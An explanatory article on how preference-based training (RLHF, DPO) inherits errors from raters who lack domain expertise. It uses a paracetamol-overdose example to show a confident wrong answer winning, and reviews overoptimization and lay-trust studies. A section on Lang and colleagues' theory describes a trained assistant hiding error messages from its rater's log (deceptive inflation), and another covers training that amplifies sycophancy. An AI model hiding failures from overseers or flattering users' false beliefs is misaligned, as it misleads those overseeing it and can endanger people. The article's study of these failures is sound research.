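# Training language models from preference rankings when raters lack domain expertise

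## How rankings train a model, and where the rater's knowledge enters

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, where it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. That text contains common errors as well as their corrections, so pre-training alone does not make a reliable assistant. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer wants the model to know about the misconception but not to repeat it in half of its answers. Developers therefore add a later stage of training, which for many models uses people's preferences. A person ranks two or more answers to the same question from best to worse, and the developer adjusts the model so that it produces more answers of the kind people ranked first. This is usually called reinforcement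 learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A rater, the person who ranks the answers, has a fairly easy job when the question asks for a polite email and a harder one when it asks about a drug dose. A lay rater (someone without training in the question's field) may be unable to tell a correct answer about poisoning from a wrong one that reads well, but still has to rank one of them first. A specialist, such as a pharmacist or a clinical toxicologist, can often tell them apart. How much this difference matters depends on how training uses the rankings.

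### From a ranking to a trained model

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a family of models built from GPT-3, is a well-documented early case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three stages of training. In the first, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. In the second, OpenAI sampled four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts and had a rater rank the answers to each prompt.

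A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. All of these pairs reflect one rater's understanding of the subject, so a rater who ranks a wrong answer first among nine records eight wins for it. Because pairs from the same ranking are not independent, the reward model overfitted within a single pass when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, so they processed the pairs from each prompt together instead.

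The reward model is the product of this second stage. It takes a question and an answer and returns one number, a score that should predict which answers raters would prefer. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If answer A has the score rA and answer B the score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. If A leads by one point, its chance is 73%, and if it leads by two, 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices more probable. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the answer the rater chose, whether or not that answer is true. If the chosen answer leads by two points, the loss is 0.13, and if it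 trails by two points, the loss is 2.13.

In the third stage, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to a further set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT). The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy toward answers that score higher. This stage uses no rankings from raters. Training maximises the expected score minus a penalty, β × KL. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the penalty's weight. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

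A developer can then collect new rankings of the improved policy's answers and repeat the process. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic did this roughly once a week for an early assistant. The raters compared two answers at a time, so each choice supplied one pair.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a policy from rankings without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result about the penalised objective. For any given reward r, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by exp(r/β). Solving for r gives β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's new and old probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the question. This term cancels because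 Bradley-Terry uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same question. A developer can then compute the loss from the policy, the starting model and the ranked pairs alone. Each update raises the probability of the answer the rater preferred and lowers that of the other, and the change is largest where the policy's implied scores disagree most with the rater. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the comparison with the starting model builds in the penalty. DPO changes little when a rater lacks the relevant knowledge, because it uses the same pairs and still treats the rater's order as the target.

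### A question about paracetamol

Suppose a user writes that they took an overdose of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) twelve hours ago and feel well. Answer A is that feeling well does not rule out liver injury, and that the user urgently needs a blood test and treatment. Answer B, written fluently and confidently, is that the lack of symptoms shows the dose was harmless.

Answer A is right. NHS Greater Glasgow & Clyde's *Paracetamol overdose* (2026), a guideline for mental health services in Scotland, requires staff to refer every reported overdose to hospital for assessment and blood tests, even without significant early symptoms, because liver damage peaks three to four days after the dose. The Scottish Intensive Care Society's *Paracetamol Overdose* explains the delay. An overdose overwhelms the liver's normal ways of clearing the drug, and the remainder turns into a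 toxic by-product, NAPQI. The liver normally neutralises NAPQI with glutathione, but once the glutathione runs out, NAPQI accumulates and kills liver cells. The patient may have some nausea, vomiting or stomach pain in the first 24 hours and then seems to improve. Without treatment, liver failure follows at 48 to 72 hours.

Twelve hours is also late. Most patients escape liver injury if they start the antidote, acetylcysteine, within eight hours of the overdose, according to *Pattern of Paracetamol Poisoning*, and this user is four hours past that. BMJ Best Practice's *Paracetamol overdose in adults* advises doctors to start acetylcysteine before the blood result arrives if the result won't be ready within eight hours of the overdose and the patient took at least 150 mg per kilogram of body weight within an hour. After a smaller dose, they wait for the result. NHS Lothian's *ADULT Care Pathway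 for paracetamol overdose 8-24 hrs* (2023) tells staff to plot the drug's concentration in the blood on a graph to find the risk to the liver. A toxicologist might therefore want answer A to include a question about how much the user took, but the case is still urgent. According to *Trends in Fomepizole Use for Acetaminophen Poisoning in the United States; 2013–2024*, paracetamol causes more of the poisoning deaths reported to US poison centers than any other substance, although early and sufficient acetylcysteine almost always prevents the worst outcome.

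But answer B looks sensible. People expect a poison to make them ill fairly soon, so someone who still feels fine half a day later seems to be safe. B contains no contradiction or suspicious source that a careful reader could catch. It wrongly infers "no harm" from "no symptoms", and only a reader who knows that this poisoning has a delayed course would notice the mistake. Answer A contradicts what the user reports and may seem alarmist.

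Experience will not reliably correct the rater either, because most overdoses that reach a hospital end well. In *Low rates of hepatotoxicity among Asian patients with paracetamol overdose*, a review of 1,024 hospital patients, 7.3% developed severe liver injury, 80.6% had normal liver tests, and all went home well. These results can't be applied to people who stay at home on B's advice, because half of the patients who got the antidote received it within six and a half hours of the overdose. But a rater who has known two or three people who survived an overdose has seen roughly the outcome that B would lead them to expect.

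### Correctness, judgement and prediction

It helps to keep three quantities apart here: whether an answer is correct, what the rater judges, and what the reward model predicts. Answer A is correct whatever anyone thinks of it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 70% of lay raters put B first. A reward model that fits those choices perfectly gives B a lead of about 0.85 points, since that is the gap at which the Bradley-Terry formula yields 70%. Its prediction is then exactly right about the raters and wrong about the liver. (How far errors of this sort distort the learned reward depends on whether they lean in one direction.)

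The accuracy figures that developers publish for reward models usually measure how often the model's predictions match raters' judgements. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the unseen group 69.6% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that, for models trained only on helpfulness rankings, the size of the gap between two answers' scores very closely predicted how often raters chose the higher-scored answer. This makes the reward model a reliable measure of what this pool of raters likes.

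Agreement between people does not directly test correctness either. On about 320 pairs, Anthropic's researchers and its raters agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers' choices were not gold labels (verdicts on correctness that a study can treat as true), so the figure does not show which side was right. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but raters can also agree because they share a mistake. Two raters who both believe that feeling well means being safe will choose answer B every time.

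Bai and colleagues also found a few comparisons on which their reward model was confidently wrong. In the worst, a user asks how US presidential elections work, and the reward model strongly preferred a tidy account of the Electoral College with the wrong numbers to an answer that admitted not knowing. The preferred answer clearly resembles answer B, though I would not treat this as proof of rater ignorance.

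The reward model had trained only on machine-written text, and the researchers wrote the wrong answer themselves, so the model may have erred because the text was unfamiliar. A rater could also mark down a bare admission of ignorance as unhelpful. Neither problem applies to Answer A.

### Taste and evidence

A rater can be wrong only if her ranking expresses a factual claim. If she ranks a short answer above a long one because she likes short answers, no fact would show her to be mistaken. If she ranks B above A because she believes B is true, her ranking expresses a factual claim, which is false. One way to tell the two kinds of ranking apart is to ask what would change her mind. If she learned that liver failure can set in on the third day, she would presumably rank A above B but still like short answers.

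*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time for, provide evidence, or have authority to decide because they represent the public. Tone falls mainly under extension, since the developer is entitled to choose how its product talks. Whether a substance is toxic at a given dose, or whether an answer about medication dosage is correct, falls under evidence, and for such questions Coyne recommends that developers choose raters with expertise in the field. He adds that developers know no more about dosage than their raters do. This weakens the common quality check of comparing raters' choices with the researchers' own, because the researchers may well lack expertise in toxicology too.

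Rankings based on taste can also be unreliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up a preference on the spot, or answer without having one. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Knowing more pharmacology would not make a rater's tastes more stable or genuine, though it could correct the choice of B.

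In practice, a rater may prefer answer B partly for its calm tone and partly because it seems true, but the reward model receives only the order of the answers, not the reasons for it. Coyne's remedy is to collect separate judgements of each quality from raters suited to judge it. Other developers score answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria, or check them automatically where the task allows it.

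### Who ranked the answers

Neither of the 2022 pipelines selected raters for medical knowledge. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. It screened applicants on how well they recognized sensitive content, agreed with the researchers' rankings, and wrote careful answers to sensitive prompts. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey about themselves, 52.6% gave an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification, 36.8% gave a master's degree, and none gave a doctorate. The published results do not break the degrees down by subject, so the group may have included a pharmacist.

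Ouyang and colleagues foresaw part of the problem and generally told raters to skip comparisons for which they lacked the expertise. This works for code in a language the rater has never learned, but less well for the paracetamol question, which is in plain English and concerns a common household drug. A rater who finds B obvious has no reason to skip it. Two other choices made such a mistake harder to catch. To limit costs, OpenAI had most comparisons ranked by a single contractor. During training, it also had raters put helpfulness above truthfulness, an order it reversed for the final evaluations.

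Anthropic recruited US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who produced about 80% of the data, and others on Upwork. Bai and colleagues chose which workers to keep mainly by the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. They told raters that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect much fact-checking, and raters often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, though a link takes only seconds to test. The researchers acknowledged this limit and thought that methods other than pure human feedback might do more for honesty.

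Those arrangements are now more than four years old and may not reflect current practice. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that rankings now generally come from paid annotators inside managed data-production systems, often on crowdwork or contractor terms. Those terms don't show whether a rater has domain expertise, since a contractor can be a toxicologist. Developers decide separately whether to send a question about an overdose to a toxicologist, and Coyne finds that technical reports often justify choices about raters only in part or give no reasons.

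## What theory says rater errors do to the learned reward

If a developer sends the overdose question to a mixed pool of raters, some will know that paracetamol poisoning has a delayed course and some won't. What the reward model learns depends heavily on how the uninformed raters choose. They may guess, which produces random error that favours neither answer. Or they may go by some feature of the text, such as a confident tone, which produces systematic error that regularly favours answers with that feature. The numbers in the worked examples below are illustrative and do not come from any study.

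### Guessing and leaning

Suppose a rater who knows the subject ranks answer A (go to hospital) above answer B (no symptoms, so no harm) 90% of the time and makes a mistake the other 10%. If every rater knows the subject, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a reward ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.20 points higher than B's.

Now suppose that only 40% of raters know and the other 60% guess. A wins

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66

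of the comparisons, and its lead falls to ln(0.66/0.34), or 0.66 points. That is less than a third of 2.20, but A is still ahead. It stays ahead however few raters know the subject, because the guesses split evenly and the informed minority decides the sign.

The result is different if the uninformed 60% all choose B because it sounds more confident. A then wins only 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of comparisons, and its lead is ln(0.36/0.64) = −0.58, so the dangerous answer B has the higher score. For A to lead, the informed share k must satisfy 0.9k > 0.5, which means more than about 56% of raters must be informed.

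The assumption that every uninformed rater chooses B is extreme. If 40% of raters are informed, A keeps its lead as long as the others choose it more than about 23% of the time. If only 10% are informed, that threshold rises to about 46%, so a mild lean towards B is enough to put B ahead. The 10% case seems more realistic in a specialist field, though only studies of real raters can show how often they choose correctly.

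If half of the uninformed 60% followed OpenAI's instruction to skip such questions, A would regain a narrow lead, winning 0.36/0.70, or 51%, of the remaining comparisons. But raters who think B is obviously better are unlikely to skip the question.

### What training does with the lead

The best policy under the penalised objective weights each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty. If there are only two answers, and A is the correct one, the odds of A after training equal its odds before training times exp(lead/β), where lead is A's reward minus the other answer's. Since exp(lead) is the odds at which raters chose A, training multiplies the model's odds of giving A by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β.

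With β = 0.2, the power is 5. A starting model that gives answer A 70% of the time has odds of 7 to 3 for A. If the uninformed raters guess, the raters' overall odds for A are 0.66/0.34, or 1.94. The fifth power of that is about 28, and multiplying it by the starting odds gives the trained model odds of about 64 to 1. If the uninformed raters choose B, the raters' odds for A are 0.56, the fifth power is 0.056, and the trained model's odds are 0.13 to 1.

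| Raters | Share choosing A | A's lead | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All know | 90% | 2.20 | over 99.9% |
| 40% know, 60% guess | 66% | 0.66 | 98% |
| 40% know, 60% choose B | 36% | −0.58 | 12% |

The model ends up much more one-sided than its raters. When 64% of raters prefer B, the model gives that dangerous answer 88% of the time. A heavier penalty reduces this effect, but it also limits the improvement when raters guess. With β = 1, the model would still be right 57% of the time in the bad case, but would improve only to 82% in the guessing case. DPO has the same optimum, so these figures apply to it too.

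Some developers leave the policy unchanged and use the reward model to pick the highest-scoring of n sampled answers, a method called best-of-n. If the reward model scores B above A, a user receives A only when all n samples are A. When each sample has a 70% chance of being A, the chance that four samples are all A is 0.7⁴, or 24%. Only which answer scores higher matters, not the size of the gap, so a 51% majority for B does as much damage as a unanimous vote.

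Real policies choose among many possible answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this case in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, which studies agreement with a user's false belief. B is arguably an example, since it confirms what the user seems to hope. They prove that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour has a positive covariance with exp(r/β) across the starting model's answers. When the penalty is heavy, the behaviour becomes more common if answers that show it have a higher mean reward than answers that don't.

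When the penalty is light, a few very high-scoring answers can affect the result more than the average score does. Suppose every correct answer scores 1, while 1% of wrong answers score 3 and the rest score 0. Wrong answers then average 0.03, far below the correct ones. At β = 1, the share of correct answers rises from 70% to 84%, but at β = 0.2 it falls to about 1%. A developer who checked only the average scores would expect an improvement.

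Shapira and colleagues also point out that the effect nearly disappears where the starting model already gives the correct answer a high probability. In the two-answer example, that probability has to be very high. With 60% of raters choosing B, a model that starts at 99% correct ends at 85%, and one that starts at 99.9% ends at about 98%. Even in the second case, wrong answers become more than seventeen times as common.

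All of these figures describe the exact optimum of the penalised objective. A real training run approximates that optimum and may stop well short of it, in which case the model moves less far, usually in the same direction. The figures also assume that the developer counts every rater's choice equally, but some methods estimate how reliable each rater is.

### Why more rankings do not help

Extra rankings bring the measured share closer to the true share in the pool. When the uninformed raters guess, a single ranking wrongly puts B first 34% of the time. A majority of 25 independent rankings does so about 5% of the time, and a majority of 101 almost never does. When the uninformed raters choose B, extra rankings make this error more likely. A single ranking puts B first 64% of the time, a majority of 25 does so more than 90% of the time, and a majority of 101 does so more than 99% of the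 time.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* draws the same distinction for errors that may come from strain on raters. It is a hypothesis paper and does not measure the effect, but its statistical argument also applies to errors caused by a lack of expertise. Independent errors centred on the right preference average out as the dataset grows, but errors that lean one way remain, even if no rater influences another. If the errors are also correlated across raters, the dataset contains less information than its size suggests.

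A developer can average out random errors without paying 25 people to rank the answers to each question, because a reward model pools what it learns from similar pairs across thousands of questions. If raters share a misconception, however, the model learns it just as effectively.

### How a taste for style spreads

The reward model scores every question with the same network, so a preference it learns from emails and recipes can affect its scores for drug questions, even if no lay rater ever sees a drug question. The overdose example has so far left out this effect.

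*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) explains how a reward model can come to overvalue answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the model may learn to reward length even where it adds nothing. Length may also go along with quality only because informative answers tend to be long, in which case selecting for length produces longer answers that are no more informative. The researchers had seen optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

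A confident tone could work the same way. Suppose confident answers to everyday questions are usually right, and the reward model learns to add one point for confidence. In the overdose pair, B gets that point. A can win only if the reward model can detect that A is correct and adds more than one point for it. A reward model that has learned little toxicology would have to score the pair mostly on tone.

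Some evidence suggests that reward models rely on style more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that superficial features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models and −0.12 with the choices of people. These features were unevenly distributed between chosen and rejected answers in the training data, which the models could exploit. This is worse than simply inheriting raters' errors, because the models favoured features that people slightly disliked. The result is not specific to drug questions.

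The spread could also be beneficial. A reward model starts out as a language model and may encode a good deal of pharmacology from pre-training. If raters reliably prefer true answers on everyday questions, the reward model could learn to reward truth and apply that to questions the raters can't judge. Theory alone doesn't settle whether a network will learn to reward truth or tone, since both can fit the everyday rankings. Model size may matter. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studies DPO and related methods, found that smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length.

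### Raters who see or know only part of what matters

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain a rater's choices by her beliefs, which the percentages above don't capture. In their model, an AI system acts in an environment and the rater sees only part of what happens. She forms a belief about the rest, then compares two options by the value she expects under that belief, with the same kind of choice probabilities as in Bradley-Terry. Standard training treats her choices as if she had seen everything. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, this training therefore favours whichever policy looks best to her.

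They measure the gap between appearance and reality with two errors. Overestimation error is the amount by which the rater overvalues what happened, and zero if she doesn't. Underestimation error is the amount by which she undervalues it. They use these to define two kinds of failure, in which they compare a policy with a reference policy, here the truly best one:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and also looks better to the rater.
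- Overjustification: the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference but is actually worse.

The paper's main theorem is that if the best-looking policy is not truly best, and the truly best policy is not best-looking, the best-looking one must show at least one of two failures. How good a policy looks, minus how good it is, equals its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. This difference must be larger for the best-looking policy than for the truly best one, because the best-looking policy looks better but is worse. It must therefore have a higher overestimation error, which is deceptive inflation, a lower underestimation error, which is overjustification, or both.

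In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the rater reads. If the rater is not suspicious enough of a log without errors, the assistant learns to hide them. In another example, the rater is too suspicious of missing output, and the assistant learns to produce a long log that the rater would rather not read. Similarly, a distrustful rater could push a model answering a drug question to bury "go to hospital now" under a page of biochemistry.

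The overdose pair also fits the definitions of deceptive inflation and overjustification. Suppose the correct answer, A, is worth +1 and the wrong answer, B, is worth −1, but a lay rater thinks there is an 80% chance that B is correct and a 20% chance that A is. To the rater, B then looks worth 0.6 and A looks worth −0.6. Switching from A to B raises the overestimation error from 0 to 1.6 and makes the model look better, which meets the definition of deceptive inflation. The switch also lowers the underestimation error from 1.6 to 0 while making the model worse, which meets the formal definition of overjustification, although B doesn't justify anything. Neither definition requires the model to intend to deceive anyone, or even to represent the truth internally.

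Lang and colleagues extend the argument to DPO. They also find that a developer who knew the rater's beliefs exactly could sometimes infer the rater's real values. In other cases, no amount of data would be enough, because two different sets of values would produce the same choices. For example, if a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, the rankings reveal only the average value of the two outcomes. In small simulations with an artificial rater, standard training led to a suboptimal action in all four settings. Training that took the rater's beliefs into account led to the best action in three, but the researchers attributed one of those results to luck.

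The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, that the rater has fixed values and chooses according to the formula, and that the policy is fully optimal for the learned reward. If the rater knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly about its environment, appearance would match reality and the problem would vanish, but Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic. They also regard the choice formula as an optimistic simplification, since real people don't follow it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues more generally that a single fixed setting for how rationally people choose cannot capture biases that vary with context.

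#### Seeing everything and still not knowing

A lay rater can read the overdose answers in full but lacks the knowledge to judge them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the theory to such raters, using the example of someone who reads a whole attempted proof and cannot tell whether it is correct. The paper describes each answer by its features, such as correctness, and treats the answer's value as the sum of those features, each weighted by how much the rater cares about it. The rater's feedback is based on the features she believes the answer has, which may differ from its actual features.

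A developer might correct for this by working out how much the rater values each feature. Suppose she scores answers on correctness and calm tone. She gives answer B a 4 because she believes it is correct and calm, and answer A a 0 because she believes it is neither. From these scores the developer can infer only that her two weights add up to 4. On an everyday question she then gives 3 to an answer that is correct but brusque, so correctness must be worth 3 to her and calmness 1. In fact A is correct but not calm, and B is calm but wrong, so by her own values A deserves 3 and B deserves 1, and she should have ranked A first.

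This works because the rater's beliefs about the answers vary enough to separate her two weights. Lang and Forré call a model of her beliefs complete when her feedback leaves no ambiguity about the true values. The model is complete if the combinations of features she believes she sees linearly span all the combinations that really occur. If she believed that every calm answer was correct and every brusque one wrong, we could not separate the weights from her scores.

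But the developer also needs to know what the rater believed about each answer and which answer is correct. For a drug question, somebody still has to supply the knowledge the rater lacks. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal features of a large AI model might stand in for an exact account of the rater's beliefs, but the proposal is preliminary and they haven't tested it.

#### Beliefs about the model itself

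Raters may also hold beliefs about what the system will be able to do after training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but a rater who chooses it may train an imperfect driver to take it and go over the edge. A rater might make a similar mistake by preferring an answer with a complicated dose calculation because she assumes the model can do arithmetic.

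The loss from rater errors has a proven limit. If the rater's estimate of an action's long-run value differs by δ from the estimate that would lead to the best trained policy, the loss is at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much later outcomes count. With γ = 0.9, the loss could reach 10δ. If only the immediate outcome counts, γ is 0 and the loss is at most δ. The proof assumes preferences without noise and a policy that stores a separate choice for each situation and follows every preference. A language model generalizes from one question to another, so a mistaken ranking can affect answers that this limit doesn't cover.

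In a simulated grid with cliffs, training generally worked best when the rater knew how often the system would move at random. But when it did so 10% of the time, a rater who assumed it never did produced better training than one who knew the true rate. Dandekar and colleagues also tested people, using videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched safe driving, another watched crashes, and a control group watched neither. The analysis used 138 participants, 46 in each group, and included only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. People who had seen the crashes chose cautious driving more often than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. The control group did not differ significantly from either. A rater's view of the system can therefore affect her rankings, but the experiment didn't test whether she can recognize a false statement.

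### Optimizing the reward too far

Optimizing a policy against a reward model can go wrong even when the labels are correct. The reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so its scores are only a proxy for what the labels reflect. Training a policy to maximize those scores tends to favor outputs that the reward model scores too high. This is called overoptimization, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

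Gao and colleagues measured it without human raters. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and declared its scores to be the truth, or "gold". It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and from these they trained smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy, with reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and watched the gold score. It first rose and then fell while the proxy score continued to climb. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

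- best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model and its data. For best-of-n the peak comes at d = a/(2b), and beyond d = a/b the policy is worse than where it began. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from runs with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted a run with 60,000. Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, though the researchers warn that this could depend on their settings.

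Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, this random error slows the rise of the gold score but cannot make it fall. If the noise varies as much as the gold score, the gold score rises by half a point for each point gained on the proxy. They attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to systematic error, which arises when the policy reaches unfamiliar kinds of answers where features such as length no longer go with quality. Collecting new comparisons of those answers should help. Under simplifying assumptions, they calculate that m rounds of data collection add b·d·log m to the final score.

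*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not fix overoptimization and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) presents a theory in which the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. A larger K is useful only if log M is comparably large.

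Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted well. It implies steeply diminishing returns, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) by only 40%. The trend persisted, with a slightly looser fit, when random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels. That is close to the 34% of rankings that favour B when the uninformed raters guess, but the errors are distributed differently. The noise is most likely to flip a label when the two answers are nearly equal in quality, whereas an uninformed rater may guess on a pair where the difference is life or death. The experiments also selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

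In both gold-model experiments, the labels come from the same source that defines the truth, perhaps with noise added. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want, including cases where raters choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. If lay raters judged the overdose question, the "gold" curve would measure lay approval. A larger reward model, more data and new rounds of ranking would all bring the policy closer to that approval, and so to answer B.

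Early stopping would not help much either, because when most raters prefer B, correctness falls from the first step of training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score rose before it fell, so a developer could stop near the peak. The fall in the two-answer example, from 70% correct to 12%, also takes a KL divergence of only about 0.75. By the best-of-n formula, that is roughly the divergence from picking the best of four or five answers, while Gao and colleagues' largest best-of-n experiment, with 60,000 samples, reached about 10.

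## Studies of what lay and specialist raters can tell

The worked examples assumed that raters without the relevant knowledge either guess or always choose the confident wrong answer. Real people presumably do something in between, and it matters a good deal whether they pick the right answer 40% or 60% of the time. Researchers have mostly studied this by showing people one medical answer at a time and asking whether it is accurate or trustworthy. Hardly any asked for rankings, and none trained a model on the judgements.

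### Lay readers and GPT-3's medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 medical questions that registered doctors had answered on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, answer them too. Four physicians marked each of GPT-3's answers as "accurate", "maybe accurate" or "not accurate". An answer counted as highly accurate if at most two physicians chose "maybe accurate" and none chose "not accurate". By this rule, 56% of the answers had high accuracy and 44% had low accuracy.

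The researchers selected 30 high-accuracy and 30 low-accuracy GPT-3 answers, added 30 answers by doctors, and ran three experiments with 100 online participants each. Every participant read ten answers. In one experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written each answer, and did no better than chance. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers and for low-accuracy GPT-3 answers, and 53% of the time for high-accuracy ones. Their confidence averaged nearly 4 on a five-point scale whether they had guessed right or wrong.

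People may fail to recognize a machine's writing but still notice its mistakes. Another experiment comes closer to a rater's task because its 96 participants judged the quality of answers without knowing where they came from.

| Lay participants' judgement | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid (share answering yes) | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
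| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Understood the answer (1–5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

People accepted 87% of the low-accuracy answers, which is the false positive rate if every low-accuracy answer is treated as wrong. High-accuracy answers scored significantly better than doctors' answers on validity, trust and completeness. Low-accuracy answers did not differ significantly from doctors' answers on any of these measures. Willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

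The doctors came last, which is a little odd. The three groups of answers had similar length, sentiment and readability scores, but participants found GPT-3's answers easier to understand. Some of the doctors' answers contain typos and broken sentences. One user asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied in one tidy sentence that the operation might help but wasn't guaranteed to. A reader who doesn't know the usual cause can't tell that the operation doesn't treat it.

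There are two reasons to be careful with the 87%. First, an answer counted as "low accuracy" even if three physicians chose "maybe" and the fourth chose "yes", so the group could include answers that nobody had called wrong. Second, the physicians knew that a machine had written the answers. In a follow-up, three of them also graded the doctors' answers, while six other physicians graded both sets without knowing the source. The six saw no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3 and the doctors, but the three who knew the source marked GPT-3 much lower. Part of the 44% may therefore reflect the physicians' opinion of AI rather than errors in the text.

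In the remaining experiment, participants saw answers labeled as coming from a doctor, from AI or from a doctor assisted by AI. The "doctor" label raised trust in high-accuracy GPT-3 answers but did not significantly change trust in low-accuracy ones. Participants may have noticed some difference in quality after all, but the experiment can't show whether they did. The journal NEJM AI published a later version of the work as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025).

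### When lay readers spot the mistake

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, got a much more encouraging result. In August 2025 they surveyed 115 people, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, about 15 short exchanges with a chatbot. Three exchanges covered each of five problems: chest pain, a rash, a headache with visual disturbance, heartburn, and a child with a high fever. The chatbot's advice was right in ten exchanges and wrong in five. For each exchange, participants said how far they agreed that the advice was accurate, that the chatbot sounded confident, that they would follow the advice and that they would seek a second opinion.

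On average, 75% of participants agreed that correct advice was accurate, and 23% agreed that wrong advice was accurate. 58% rejected the wrong advice, and the rest were neutral. Participants trusted wrong advice about two points less than correct advice on a seven-point scale. Participants' age, confidence in understanding health information and previous use of chatbots made no significant difference.

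The kind of mistake probably explains much of the gap between a false positive rate of 23% and one of 87%. Denecke and Gabarron had an AI tool write deliberately wrong answers, and some were rather crude. In the heartburn exchange, the chatbot told the user to ignore the problem because heartburn is never dangerous, and 11% of participants accepted this. In the wrong headache answer, the chatbot blamed eye strain or dehydration and recommended rest and water. Like answer B in the overdose example, this is what a sensible friend might say, and 36% accepted it.

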